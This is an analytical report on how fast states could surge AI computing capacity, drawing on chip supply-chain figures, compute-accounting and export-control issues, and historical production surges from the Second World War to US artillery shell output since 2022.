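# How Quickly States Can Expand AI Computing Capacity, and What Compute Accounting and Export Controls Must Anticipate

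## What it means to expand computing capacity

AI computing capacity, or "compute", is the amount of processing that a company or country can carry out on AI chips, the specialised processors used to train AI systems and run them for users. Compute is one of the three technical inputs to AI, with data and algorithms, and the only one with a physical form. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why governments can govern it: large groups of chips are hard to hide, sellers can withhold them from buyers, their processing power is easy to measure, and very few firms make them. Governments have acted on this by subsidising domestic chip factories, and the United States has also restricted what companies may sell to China.

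A government that wanted much more compute quickly could get some of it almost immediately by taking over chips that are already running. It would have to get the rest from factories, some of which do not exist yet.

### From wafer to data centre

An AI chip starts as part of a wafer, a twelve-inch disc of silicon on which a fabrication plant ("fab") prints many copies of a circuit. Each copy is a die, and the share of dies that work is the yield. A wafer produces dozens of usable AI dies, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS.

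The logic die does the arithmetic and needs a very fast supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of ordinary memory dies stacked on top of one another, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce nearly all of it. Advanced packaging then joins logic dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The finished package is sold as an AI chip.

Manufacturers mount the chips in servers with ordinary processors and networking equipment. Nvidia's Blackwell chips usually come in racks of 72 (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*). The racks go into a data centre, a building with a large power supply and cooling. The whole site draws about twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Sales*.

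These steps take time even when every plant and building is ready. Epoch AI assumes that a logic wafer is finished about ten weeks before the chip is sold, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. The chips must then be installed, which took CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, about three months in May 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year. A wafer that leaves the fab today therefore becomes working compute in roughly three to five months, not counting the time it spent in the fab.

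### The stock and what adds to it

The compute stock is the processing power of all the AI chips that a country or company holds at a given moment. Production capacity is the number of chips, or wafers, that existing plants can make in a month. A country can have a large stock and no chip factories, as most buyers of Nvidia chips do, but news reports often confuse the two measures.

Counting chips one by one would mislead, because a new model may do many times the work of an old one. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024:

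H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak operations per second of the chip ÷ peak operations per second of an H100)

Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format now common in AI work. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This conversion can change a comparison substantially. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, a ratio of about one to four. In H100-equivalents, the figures are 880,000 and 23 million, or roughly one to twenty-five. These figures are based on the chips' specifications rather than measured performance. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so the gap in work actually done is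 probably wider.

Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Of these, about 16 million were in operation if installation lags sale by one quarter, or about 12 million if it lags by two. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that roughly 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States.

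For a single country, the stock changes from year to year according to an identity, a sum that holds by definition:

Next year's stock = this year's stock − retirements + domestic output + legal imports + smuggled chips

"Domestic output" here means chips that stay in the country. Retirements matter little now because most of the world's AI chips are only a year or two old. The remaining terms can overlap. Much of Huawei's output, for example, has relied on logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, some of it stockpiled and some smuggled, so a chip counted as Chinese production may depend on an earlier import. The sum also leaves out chips that a country's companies rent abroad, which give them compute without adding to the national stock.

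The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the compute in place at the end of the year was less than a year old. When the stock grows this fast, a change in the rate of production soon matters more than everything built before.

### The factory formula and five ways to expand

What a factory makes in a given period is a product of four terms:

Output = machines × hours run × units per hour × yield

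Because the terms multiply, a low value in any one of them leaves room to expand output. A workshop that runs 40 hours a week can raise its output to 4.2 times its current level by running all 168 hours with the same machines, if it can find the workers and materials. Governments expanded production this way in wartime. Chip plants already run day and night, so extra shifts would add little.

The formula applies separately to logic wafers, memory and packaging, and the scarcest of the three limits the number of finished chips. Doubling the supply of logic dies without adding HBM leaves unused dies in storage. Total compute is the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each, so a better design adds compute even when the factory's output stays flat.

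A state can expand its computing capacity in five ways. It can use its existing computing hardware differently, which involves no factories. It can run factories for longer, or raise their speed and yield. It can also add production machines, by converting factories that now make something else or by building new ones.

A state may be able to devote more computing capacity to the most advanced AI without adding chips, because much of the world's AI compute is used for other purposes. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025. They rent much of it out or use it for tasks such as selecting the posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier model developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world total. Companies can transfer the use of large blocks of compute by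 contract. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents owned by its competitor xAI. A government could presumably order such a transfer, though this would stop whatever the chips were doing before. It could also press for higher utilisation, the share of a chip's possible output that it delivers, since processors in large clusters spend part of their time waiting for data.

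**Running plants longer.** TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines, which make the newest AI chips, ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025. CNAS reports that they have run near and even above 100% since late that year, partly because TSMC has postponed maintenance. Going from 70% to 100% raises output by about 43%, but a plant can make that gain only once. The output gained by postponing maintenance will presumably be lost later, when the machines need the work.

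Smaller dies have a higher yield, meaning that a larger share of them work. If defects fall evenly over a wafer, yield is Y = e^(−D×A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die in square centimetres. Huawei's 2025 chip had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 2026 model has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the change, because Huawei now depends more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, whose process is less mature than TSMC's. At an illustrative defect density of 0.2 per square centimetre, the larger die would yield about 26% and the smaller about 45%. The same wafers would then give about 70% more working silicon, though each chip would contain less of it.

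**Converting capacity from other uses.** Some components have far more capacity to convert than others. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers, according to Epoch AI. Phones, personal computers and networking equipment used most of the remaining logic. AI companies could therefore get more wafers by outbidding phone makers for production slots, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) and CNAS observe, but other buyers had almost no packaging or HBM to give up. Memory makers can switch lines from ordinary memory to HBM, but a converted line produces only a quarter to a third as many gigabytes because HBM uses more wafers per gigabyte.

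CNAS holds that buyers are running out of room to outbid others for logic-chip capacity too, and that long contracts make some capacity unavailable at any price. These contracts limit buyers more than governments, since a state with emergency powers might override them. But it could do so only for plants on its own territory, and most of the relevant plants are in Taiwan and South Korea.

**Building new plant.** A new fab takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer, according to the same report. Building new plant is the only one of the five ways to expand capacity that is not limited by what already exists.

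A state can change how it uses existing computing capacity within days, but building a new fab takes longer. How much capacity a determined state could add within a year depends on how quickly the other three methods work and how much each can contribute before it is exhausted.

### Compute accounting, export controls and surges

Compute accounting is the systematic recording of how much AI compute exists, where it is, who holds it and what they use it for. It began within individual organisations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared it to financial bookkeeping and found that it had no generally accepted standard, although many large companies log their own use in detail. What is counted matters legally because some laws apply only above a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places additional requirements on models trained with more than 10^25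 operations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would exclude discarded branches of the work from the count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) opposes this because developers could then hide substantial parts of a project from regulators. National totals also depend on what is counted. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 chips, while You and colleagues estimate about 800,000. They suspect that the official figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips as one possible remedy.

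Export controls are laws that forbid the sale of listed goods to certain foreign buyers unless the government grants a licence. American controls cover the most capable AI chips and the advanced equipment for making them. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) describes their aim as undercutting Chinese access to leading-edge AI. A ban on chips reduces the legal imports in the stock identity, while a ban on equipment works more slowly, by limiting the number and quality of machines in the factory formula. Later rules added HBM, whose supply limits how many chips a country can finish, however many logic dies it has. Heim and colleagues warn that fixed thresholds and lists of controlled goods go out of date fairly quickly as technology changes.

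Compute accounting and export controls both depend on forecasts. An inspector has to judge whether a declared total is plausible, and an official who drafts a control has to judge what the other country could make or obtain without the forbidden goods. Extending past growth is an easy way to make these judgments, but it fails in a surge, which is a rise well above the previous trend that a state deliberately brings about.

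Suppose a country starts the year with a million H100-equivalents and is expected to triple its stock to three million. If it doubles its additions for the whole year, it ends with five million. If it doubles them only in the last quarter, it ends with 3.5 million, about 17% above the forecast. Most of Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. An outside observer with estimates no better than that could not distinguish the late surge from estimation error, even though the country would by then be adding a million H100-equivalents a quarter, twice the forecast rate.

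Latent capacity is a further problem for export controls. It consists of idle plants, stored parts, convertible production lines and powered sites that a state could bring into use quickly, and figures for past output do not show it. Epoch AI estimates that stored and smuggled HBM could support about 430,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026, well over a quarter of the year's total. How much these reserves matter depends on the control's purpose. By the same estimate, Huawei's output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's in 2028 even if it smuggled ten times as much usable HBM that year as its entire domestic supply. That would do little to undermine a policy of staying ahead of China, but a policy meant to hold China below a fixed amount of compute would have failed.

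## Wartime production records: shifts, labour, conversion and new plant

During the Second World War, the United States ran its factories for longer hours, sped them up, converted them and built new ones within about four years, and officials recorded much of this month by month. Munitions output (weapons, ammunition, ships, aircraft and military vehicles) rose from about $500 million a month in 1940 to more than $5 billion a month by the summer of 1943. These figures come from *War Production in 1944* (1945), the annual report of the War Production Board, which directed American war industry. The Board valued munitions at August 1943 prices, so the rise in the first two rows below reflects quantity, not inflation.

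| | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions output, $ billion | 8.5 | 31.6 | 56.4 | 61.3 |
| of which aircraft, $ billion | 1.8 | 6.3 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Spending on new plant and other facilities, $ billion | 16.7 | 21.8 | 15.0 | 9.3 |
| Workers in manufacturing, mining and construction, millions | 16.4 | 18.5 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| Unemployed, millions | 5.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Manufacturing workers leaving their jobs each month, per 100 | 3.9 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 6.8 |

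US spending on facilities peaked in 1942, and munitions output peaked early in 1944. American plants made about six times as many aircraft a month in 1944 as in the 18 months before the country entered the war in December 1941. Monthly output measured by airframe weight rose about fifteenfold because the planes had also become much heavier.

No source divides this rise neatly among longer hours, new workers, conversion and new plant. The terms of the factory formula are multiplied together, so any split depends on the order in which they are counted. But the records show roughly how much each could raise output, and how soon.

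### How much slack the economy had

Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, a study for the US National Defense University, argues that American war production was no miracle. The country had abundant raw materials, a large skilled workforce and two oceans between its factories and enemy bombers, and it started from a depressed base. In the chapter *U.S. Production in World War II*, he compares the war with the early 1920s. Total industrial output rose 45% from 1941 to 1944, compared with 38% in peacetime from 1921 to 1924. It rose 53% from 1921 to 1925 but only 25% from 1941 to 1945, because war production wound down in 1945.

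The comparison makes growth in the 1920s look faster than it was, because 1921 was a slump year. Even so, American industry as a whole grew at a fast but familiar rate during the war, while weapons output grew far faster. Aircraft production rose from 5,865 planes in 1939 to 96,379 in 1944. Gropman attributes the gap to massive conversion of existing industry and generous government funding for new factories.

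The Board's national accounts support his claim. In 1939 prices, yearly war output rose by $44 billion between 1941 and 1944, while total output rose by only $24 billion. The other $20 billion came out of civilian production. Purchases of durable consumer goods, such as cars and refrigerators, fell by about 60%.

Unemployment fell by about 4.2 million from 1941 to 1944, and the labour force grew by about 8.3 million as women, young people, pensioners and disabled people took jobs. The armed forces absorbed 9.8 million of these 12.5 million people, which left fewer than three million extra workers for the civilian economy. Many new factory workers were therefore replacing men who had gone to fight. Women held a record 16.4 million non-farm jobs in 1944. Recruiters also moved workers between regions and brought some from the West Indies.

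Sources disagree about how much slack remained in the economy when the country entered the war. Gropman counts five million unemployed at the end of 1941, while Ilzetzki (2023) considers the economy close to full employment by then in *Learning by Necessity*, a study of wartime aircraft plants. The disagreement matters more for interpreting the early growth than the later growth, because by 1943 only a million people were out of work, yet munitions output was nearly 80% higher than in 1942.

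### What longer hours and extra shifts could deliver

Extra shifts let a factory produce more without new buildings or machinery, but labour hours rise in proportion to output because each shift needs its own crew. A second 40-hour shift doubles machine time and a third triples it. Running all 168 hours of the week gives the maximum of 4.2 times the original machine time, but leaves no hours for maintenance. Producing 4.2 times the original output takes 4.2 times the parts and materials, and either 4.2 crews working 40-hour weeks or 3.5 crews working 48-hour weeks.

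Most aircraft plants worked little more than one shift before the war, leaving much of their machine time unused, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces. The plants built fewer than 4,000 planes in 1938, but planners estimated that they could build 15,000 a year, which is close to the theoretical ceiling. The historians thought this estimate too optimistic because the 1938 total included light civilian aircraft, and military planes take far more work to build.

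Ilzetzki has measured how much of this room the plants used. Aircraft makers reported the number of worker-hours in each shift to the Army Air Forces every month, and from these reports he calculates:

Shift utilisation = worker-hours actually worked in a week ÷ (workers on the first shift × 168)

A plant scores 100% if it runs around the clock, seven days a week, with the same number of workers at all hours. The median plant that built airframes (aircraft without their engines) peaked at 52% at the end of 1942, equivalent to about 87 fully staffed hours a week. Ilzetzki gives 35%, or about 60 hours, as typical of the years before and after the war. The wartime peak was therefore about 1.5 times the peacetime level, or 2.2 times a single 40-hour shift. The typical plant reached only about half the maximum, even though the industry had some of the highest priority in the country and was in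 its most strained year.

Utilisation fell rapidly from 1943 while output kept rising. Added shifts helped in the first year of the war, but they cannot explain the later growth.

Plants had less room to lengthen each worker's week. The average production worker in the median airframe plant worked nearly 50 hours a week in 1942 and about 45 from 1943. The War Production Board surveyed plants that had tried a ten-hour day and found diminishing output, with more absence, illness and accidents as fatigue built up. It concluded that six eight-hour days were the best schedule for most factories over long periods. Moving from a 40-hour week to that 48-hour schedule adds at most 20% to each worker's output.

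Longer working weeks could still raise output in an industry that was short of workers. Anthracite mines lost 3,500 workers in 1944, but miners' average week rose from 38.8 to 41.5 hours and output increased by 7%. Tyre factories moved from a six-day to a seven-day week late that year and set a record for heavy tyre production, though the report was published too early to show how long workers could sustain that schedule.

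Steel is a closer parallel to chip plants because steel furnaces also ran day and night. American mills raised ingot production from 83 million tons in 1941 to 90 million in 1944, an increase of about 8%, while munitions output grew sevenfold.

Plants also struggled to keep workers. In 1943 manufacturers lost 7.3 of every 100 workers each month. At that rate, a plant with 1,000 jobs had to fill almost 900 vacancies a year to keep its workforce constant. Most of those who left had quit, usually for another war job. Absence was higher in large plants, in towns with labour shortages and in plants that scheduled more than 48 hours a week. It was also higher among women, many of whom ran households on top of their shifts, while shops did not always adjust their opening hours to suit them.

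The Board reports that incentive schemes, which tied wages to output, raised production per hour by about 40% within 90 days, while wages rose by 15 to 20%. About a million workers joined such schemes in 1944. The figures come from reports to the wage regulator, and plants with the most room for improvement may have been the most likely to adopt a scheme.

Idle capacity also became harder to restore once its workers left. In the summer of 1944, aircraft companies expected an early victory and cut their orders for aluminium sheet, so the mills laid off workers. When the German counter-offensive in December raised demand again, the mills still had their machines but could not rebuild their workforce in time. The Board found that rebuilding a crew was often harder than first recruiting it, because many of the women had returned to their homes and other workers had stopped looking for jobs. An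 inspector who counted only the machinery would have overstated how much those mills could produce at short notice.

### Converting factories

Before the war, army officials surveyed about 20,000 industrial plants and earmarked roughly half of them for conversion to particular munitions. The plan had little effect. The law required competitive bidding, so the Air Corps could not simply place orders with the plants it had chosen, and surveys were often out of date by the time officials finished them.

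A more practical idea was the "educational order", a small contract that let a company learn to make an unfamiliar weapon before anyone needed it in quantity. The War Department had asked for such orders since 1927, and Congress authorised them in 1938. At least part of the delay in converting the car industry was political. Aircraft manufacturers opposed educational orders for car makers because they did not want to train future competitors, and the War Department respected their wishes until 1940. Ford, Chrysler and Hudson did not receive their $11 million of orders to prepare for bomber production until 1941.

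Car makers' methods were hard to apply to aircraft because they need thousands of identical parts, and aircraft makers still built planes largely by hand to each customer's specification. Ilzetzki describes a compromise in which the armed forces agreed to buy standard models and sent the finished planes to separate centres for modification. By 1942 the aircraft industry had switched to mass production, and the car industry was converting to aircraft and aircraft parts. Car makers built no new cars for civilians after that year.

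Conversion was faster where the machines had made the product before. Military demand for cotton duck, a heavy cloth used for tents, dropped early in 1944, and mills moved their looms to other fabrics. When demand returned, the Board ordered suitable looms back to duck and gave the mills priority for labour, and the army released some skilled workers. Output rose 60% between the second and fourth quarters of the year. Work was much slower on products whose designs kept changing. Each new design of a plane or radar set required new drawings, orders for parts, retraining and a changeover on the factory floor, and the Board blamed design changes for most of its delays with radar, tanks and aircraft in 1944.

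### Building new plant

President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes in May 1940. By August, seven weeks after Congress had voted money for 4,000 aircraft, the War Department had signed contracts for only 33. Manufacturers refused to sign because Congress had just lowered the profit limit on aircraft contracts from 12% to 8%. They also feared that a short emergency would leave them with empty factories, and wanted to write off the cost of new plant against tax over five years instead of sixteen to twenty. Congress gave way on both points in early October, five months after Roosevelt's call.

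The expansion would have started even later without foreign money. By the end of June 1940, Britain and France had committed $72 million to enlarging American aircraft plants and speeding up production. *Expansion of Aircraft Production* suggests that their spending brought peak production forward by as much as a year.

Plant construction then moved quickly. Aircraft, engine and propeller plants had 13 million square feet of floor space in January 1940, 25 million a year later, and more than 167 million by 1943, almost thirteen times the 1940 figure. The government paid almost 90% of the cost, usually by building the plant itself and leaving a private company to run it. According to the official history, the necessary capacity was virtually complete by late 1942, less than a year after the country entered the war. Aircraft output peaked in the first half of 1944, more than three and a half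 years after the President's call, and construction accounted for only part of that time. Ilzetzki finds that new floor space came into use about nine months after the money was spent, a much shorter wait than for a chip fab.

The delay is clearer in industries that started almost from nothing. Annual production of synthetic rubber was 8,000 tons in 1941, 22,000 in 1942, 232,000 in 1943 and 753,000 in 1944. A forecast that extended the trend at the end of 1942 would have missed nearly all of the growth that followed. In the week after Pearl Harbor, planners set a 1943 target of 49 million pounds of magnesium a month, mainly for incendiary bombs. Output peaked at 42 million pounds in January 1944. Demand was already falling by then, and the Board scheduled only 7.5 million pounds a month for 1945.

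Building new plant also reduces current output. Gropman stresses that the government had to divert scarce materials, machinery and labour to factory construction. It could accept the lost output because it planned for a long war. Factory construction cost about $2 billion in 1940, more than $4 billion in 1941 and almost $8.5 billion in 1942. Figures for finished weapons in those years would have understated future production, but the building sites were visible a year or two before production rose.

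### The Soviet Union and Germany

The size of a surge depends heavily on how far a country has already mobilised at the start of the period measured. The United States was at peace for most of 1941, and the Board estimated that its output of combat munitions in 1944 was nine times that of 1941. Among the countries already at war, the other Allies' output not quite doubled over the same period, and that of Germany, Japan and their partners rose by about three-quarters.

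The Soviet Union had little peacetime slack left. A decree of June 1940 lengthened the working week and made it a crime to leave a job without permission. After Germany invaded in June 1941, factory directors could also demand up to three hours of overtime a day. In the second half of that year, railways carried some 1,500 large factories to the Urals, Siberia and Central Asia, along with many of their workers. Aircraft output fell sharply while the machinery was in transit, then passed its earlier level during 1942. Moving a plant mainly preserved capacity rather than adding it, but was far quicker than building a replacement. Compulsion limited the turnover that troubled American employers, but it severely harmed workers and the farms that lost them. The Soviet effort also drew on American supplies, which Gropman says included thousands of machine tools and millions of tons of raw materials.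 At the Teheran Conference in 1943, Stalin put Soviet production at no more than 3,000 planes a month, against 8,000 to 10,000 for the United States.

Germany is the usual example of a country that neglected second shifts. The US Strategic Bombing Survey examined German industry in 1945 and reported that most arms factories had worked a single shift for much of the war. It concluded that the regime had not mobilised fully until 1942 because it had counted on short campaigns. Gropman follows this account when he writes that German productivity rose faster than Allied productivity once Germany gave up its Blitzkrieg strategy.

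Later historians, including Richard Overy and Adam Tooze, reject much of this picture. They argue that Germany devoted a very large share of its economy to war from the beginning, and that the rise in output after 1942 owed a good deal to earlier investment. A shortage of workers is also a simpler explanation for the single shifts. Gropman notes that rearmament had absorbed Germany's unemployed long before the war. The army then called up millions of men, and the regime turned to forced labour from occupied countries. The later view seems stronger because it explains the idle machines without assuming that a government at war overlooked them. It also implies that machines left idle at night should count as latent capacity only if the state can find people to run them.

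### Did pressure itself make plants more productive?

American aircraft plants also got more out of each hour of work. From January 1942 to the wartime peak, hours worked and floor space both grew about 2.5 times, while the number of aircraft produced grew 3.5 times. Ilzetzki estimates that total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) rose by about 35%, or roughly 250% if output is measured by aircraft weight.

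The traditional explanation is learning by doing. Engineers noticed in the 1930s that each airframe of a given type took less labour than the one before:

Hours for the Nth airframe = hours for the first × N^(−1/3)

Labour per plane falls by about 21% with each doubling of cumulative output, so the thousandth plane needs a tenth of the labour of the first. This curve partly reflects good plants getting more work, because officials sent orders to the plants they expected to deliver. Ilzetzki shows that the production lines that accumulated the most output had already been more productive the year before. A planner therefore cannot predict the productivity of a surge from the size of the order alone.

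To separate the two, he uses changes in military strategy. His data cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, which form 204 "production lines", or combinations of plant and model. For each line, they record the direct labour hours, including subcontractors' hours, that went into the last plane delivered each month. He sorts the aircraft into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters and trainers, and predicts demand on each line from the output of the same type at all other plants. In 1943, for instance, commanders wanted more fighters because they had found that bombers needed escorts, so fighter orders rose everywhere for reasons unrelated to any one factory's efficiency.

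He then estimates, in simplified form:

Change in productivity after h months = β(h) × predicted demand + controls

Productivity and demand are in logarithms, so β(h) is the percentage gain in productivity that follows a 1% rise in demand. The controls include the previous six months of output and fixed differences between lines and between months. Within a year β reaches about one-third, so a line with 10% more demand than others ends up producing about 3% more aircraft per hour. The estimate is similar after allowing for floor space and shift use. In slides from July 2021, Ilzetzki had estimated the effect at 0.2, so the exact size depends on the method.

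Ilzetzki's main finding is that lines in plants with above-median shift utilisation at the start of the war gained 60% more in output per hour after a rise in demand than lines in slacker plants, and twice as much in total factor productivity. He calls this "learning by necessity". A plant with free machine time can meet a new order by hiring another crew. For a plant with little left, extra hours become steadily more expensive, so new methods become worth their cost and disruption. Busy plants sent about 10% of their production hours to outside suppliers within six months of a rise in demand, while slacker plants did not increase their outsourcing. Absence also rose less in plants where people already worked long hours, which fits accounts of managers trying harder to keep their staff. Busy plants may also have adopted assembly-line methods faster, though Ilzetzki regards the evidence for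 this as only suggestive.

Ilzetzki keeps the same conclusion in the version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2024. Chodorow-Reich (2021), in *Discussion*, a set of comments on an early version, doubts that one can cleanly separate higher productivity from harder use of the plant. Rearranging an assembly line to fit a second one beside it, or paying a bonus to workers who hammer doors on faster, could count as either. Busy plants were also older than slack ones, and age might explain part of the difference. The gap survives when Ilzetzki controls for age, but the instrument is then very weak. Ilzetzki's online appendix gives it an F-statistic of 3, and economists usually want at least 10. The average effect of demand is therefore better supported than the extra effect in stretched plants.

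The finding may not apply to a plant that already runs without pause on highly automated equipment, since it may have no comparable improvement left to make. The median airframe plant never ran for much more than half of its possible hours, so "capacity-constrained" here means busy by 1940s standards. Many of the gains also came from replacing handwork with methods that car makers had used for decades.

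Economists long treated the falling labour hours per Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel that American yards built in large numbers, as a textbook case of learning. In work from 2001 that Ilzetzki cites, Peter Thompson found that the yards had been adding equipment all along and that more capital per worker explains a large part of the gain. Ilzetzki's own result for aircraft barely changes when he controls for each plant's investment in machinery, so the learning effect holds up better for aircraft than for ships. Forecasters who fit a learning curve to labour hours alone will attribute to experience gains that came from new machines, and will wrongly expect the same gains in a country that cannot get those machines.

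### The Controlled Materials Plan

Extra machines, workers and shifts are useless without materials, and in 1942 American factories were competing for materials as well as for machines and workers. The government tried to rank contracts by urgency, with A-1 the highest rating. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how officials gave A-1 ratings to nearly everything they reviewed and contractors passed the rating on to their suppliers, so an A-1 order soon guaranteed nothing. The government then added higher ratings. A replacement scheme required manufacturers to file detailed reports on their contracts and stocks. These reports overwhelmed the officials who had to process them.

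The Controlled Materials Plan, announced in November 1942, rationed only steel, copper and aluminium. Seven agencies, including the War Department, the Navy and the office for civilian supply, told the War Production Board how much of each metal they needed. Their requests always exceeded expected supply. The Board compared the two and gave each agency an allotment. The agency then cut its programme to fit and divided the metal among its main contractors. Each share came with a number that worked like a ration ticket. Contractors passed the number down to their suppliers until it reached a mill, which would fill the order. Cheating could bring a year in prison. Officials expected that rationing the three metals would also limit demand for other resources, because an agency with less steel would have to ask for fewer engines, bearings and workers.

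Many historians have credited the Plan with rescuing the war effort. Eliot Janeway, whose 1951 history shaped the later literature, pointed out that munitions production almost doubled between 1942 and 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff answer that the Plan came too late to deserve the credit, since it began on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory in July. The Board's figures support them. Munitions output had already passed $5 billion a month by that summer and peaked in early 1944 at about $5.3 billion, so it rose by at most about 6% after the Plan became compulsory. They add that the Plan was a retreat from central planning, since it covered fewer materials than the scheme before it and left most decisions to the agencies and their contractors.

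Totals may be the wrong test for a rationing scheme, whose purpose is to get the right mix of goods. The Board observed that the tightly controlled metals were plentiful in the first half of 1944, while textiles, lumber and leather, which it had controlled only lightly, ran short. But it also attributed the supply of metals to new smelters and larger imports, and it blamed the other shortages on a lack of labour and on substitution. Allocation probably did some good that the totals do not capture, though far less than Janeway claimed.

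Landon-Lane and Rockoff think the slow start of 1942 may need no administrative explanation. Factories took time to build, and munitions arrived in quantity once the factories were finished. They compare the mobilisation to the California gold rush of 1849, in which many people responded to the same opportunity without a central plan. The comparison understates the role of the government, which was the main customer and paid for most of the new aircraft plant. But their account fits the recorded timing. Spending on facilities peaked in 1942, before the Plan was in force, and the weapons followed over the next two years.

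## State-driven surges since 2020

The American expansion of the 1940s began with millions of unemployed workers and plants that stood idle at night. Haddick (2024), in *Mobilizing and Equipping*, argues that the United States could not repeat it because its economy already runs at full capacity. Since 2020, governments have attempted surges in single industries. China raised its output of face masks about twelvefold in a month. The US Army set out to make 100,000 artillery shells a month but was making 36,000 four years after the war in Ukraine began.

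### What American planners expected

In 2020 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tried to measure how much US arms makers could raise output with their existing plants. Its report, *Industrial Mobilization* (Cancian, Saxton and colleagues, 2020), calculated how long industry would need to replace the armed forces' entire planned inventory of each weapon.

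Pentagon budget documents gave them two production rates. The normal rate assumes one eight-hour shift, five days a week. The surge rate is the most a contractor could make with the tools it has or already plans to buy. A plant needs some time to speed up, so the formula has it work at the normal rate first:

Replacement time = lead time + (inventory − lead time × normal rate) ÷ surge rate

The Apache helicopter inventory is 639. Replacing it takes 6.5 years at the normal rate of 98 a year, and 4.8 years at the surge rate of 144 a year with a one-year lead time.

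The Apache plant could raise output by only 47%, although running three shifts instead of one should triple it. Across 38 major programmes, surge production cut the average replacement time from 13.8 years to 8.4, or by 39%, whereas tripling output would have cut it by about two-thirds. Cancian and colleagues attribute the shortfall to buildings and tools, which limit output however many people a plant employs. The median replacement time at surge rates also rose from 4.3 years in 1999 to 7.2 in 2020, and they suspect that mergers had removed spare capacity. Weapons programmes with civilian counterparts did better, with wheeled vehicles taking 3.3 years on average and other programmes 5.6.

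These estimates are probably too optimistic about the first years of a war. The formula leaves out suppliers, which amounts to assuming that parts arrive as fast as the main contractor can use them. Cancian and colleagues acknowledge that this is doubtful, because the F-35 fighter contains 300,000 different parts and replacing the 1,000 that came from Turkey took years. They based their lead times on ordinary reorders and expect a full surge to take longer. The surge rates were also unreliable. One trailer programme claimed four times its single-shift output, although only three shifts fit in a day, and other offices seem to have simply tripled the normal rate. For a very long war, the estimates may be too pessimistic, because they do not include new plants.

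### American artillery shells

The war in Ukraine tested how quickly the United States could increase production of the 155 mm artillery shell, a much simpler product than a helicopter. One plant forges and machines a hollow steel body, and another fills it with explosive and packs it. The Pentagon wanted to produce 100,000 shells a month by October 2025, about seven times the rate at the time of the invasion.

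The figures below come from Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025), Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month*, Minadeo's *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (2025), and Altman's *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (2026), which includes long quotations from a report by the Pentagon's Inspector General.

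| | Shells a month | What the Army then expected |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 14,500 | |
| 2023 | over 28,000 | 70,000 to 80,000 by the end of 2024 |
| Summer 2024 | 40,000 | 100,000 by December 2025 |
| July 2025 | 40,000 | 100,000 by spring 2026 |
| March 2026 | 36,000 | Capacity to fill 140,000 by December 2027 |

Output doubled in 2023. The Army's main new factory for shell bodies, in Mesquite, Texas, did not open until May 2024, so existing plants must have supplied most of the increase. Longer hours probably helped, but the Inspector General attributes the increase to "expansion and modernization" and gives no separate figure for extra shifts.

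After that, the programme's limiting factor was steel shell bodies, according to the Inspector General, cited in Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026). The Army had counted on the Mesquite plant for 30,000 a month. The contractor, General Dynamics, bought machinery for an older shell and tried to adapt it to the longer, heavier model the Army now uses. Officials accepted the risk because they expected this to be faster than waiting for new equipment. By March 2026 the plant had cost $469 million and had made no acceptable bodies. General Dynamics has since agreed to contribute its own money, and Bloomberg reported that it would replace the machinery.

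Vandiver (2026), in the military newspaper *Stars and Stripes*, attributes the shortfall largely to Mesquite. But output in March 2026 was 64,000 a month below the target, and Mesquite's missing 30,000 account for less than half of that. The three other body plants should together reach 71,000 a month, but the Army was getting only about half that many finished shells.

The filling plants have progressed further. If they reach 140,000 shells a month on schedule, they will be able to fill about twice as many shell bodies as those three plants can supply. Both stages had received funding, but the slower one limited total output, as memory and packaging can for AI chips.

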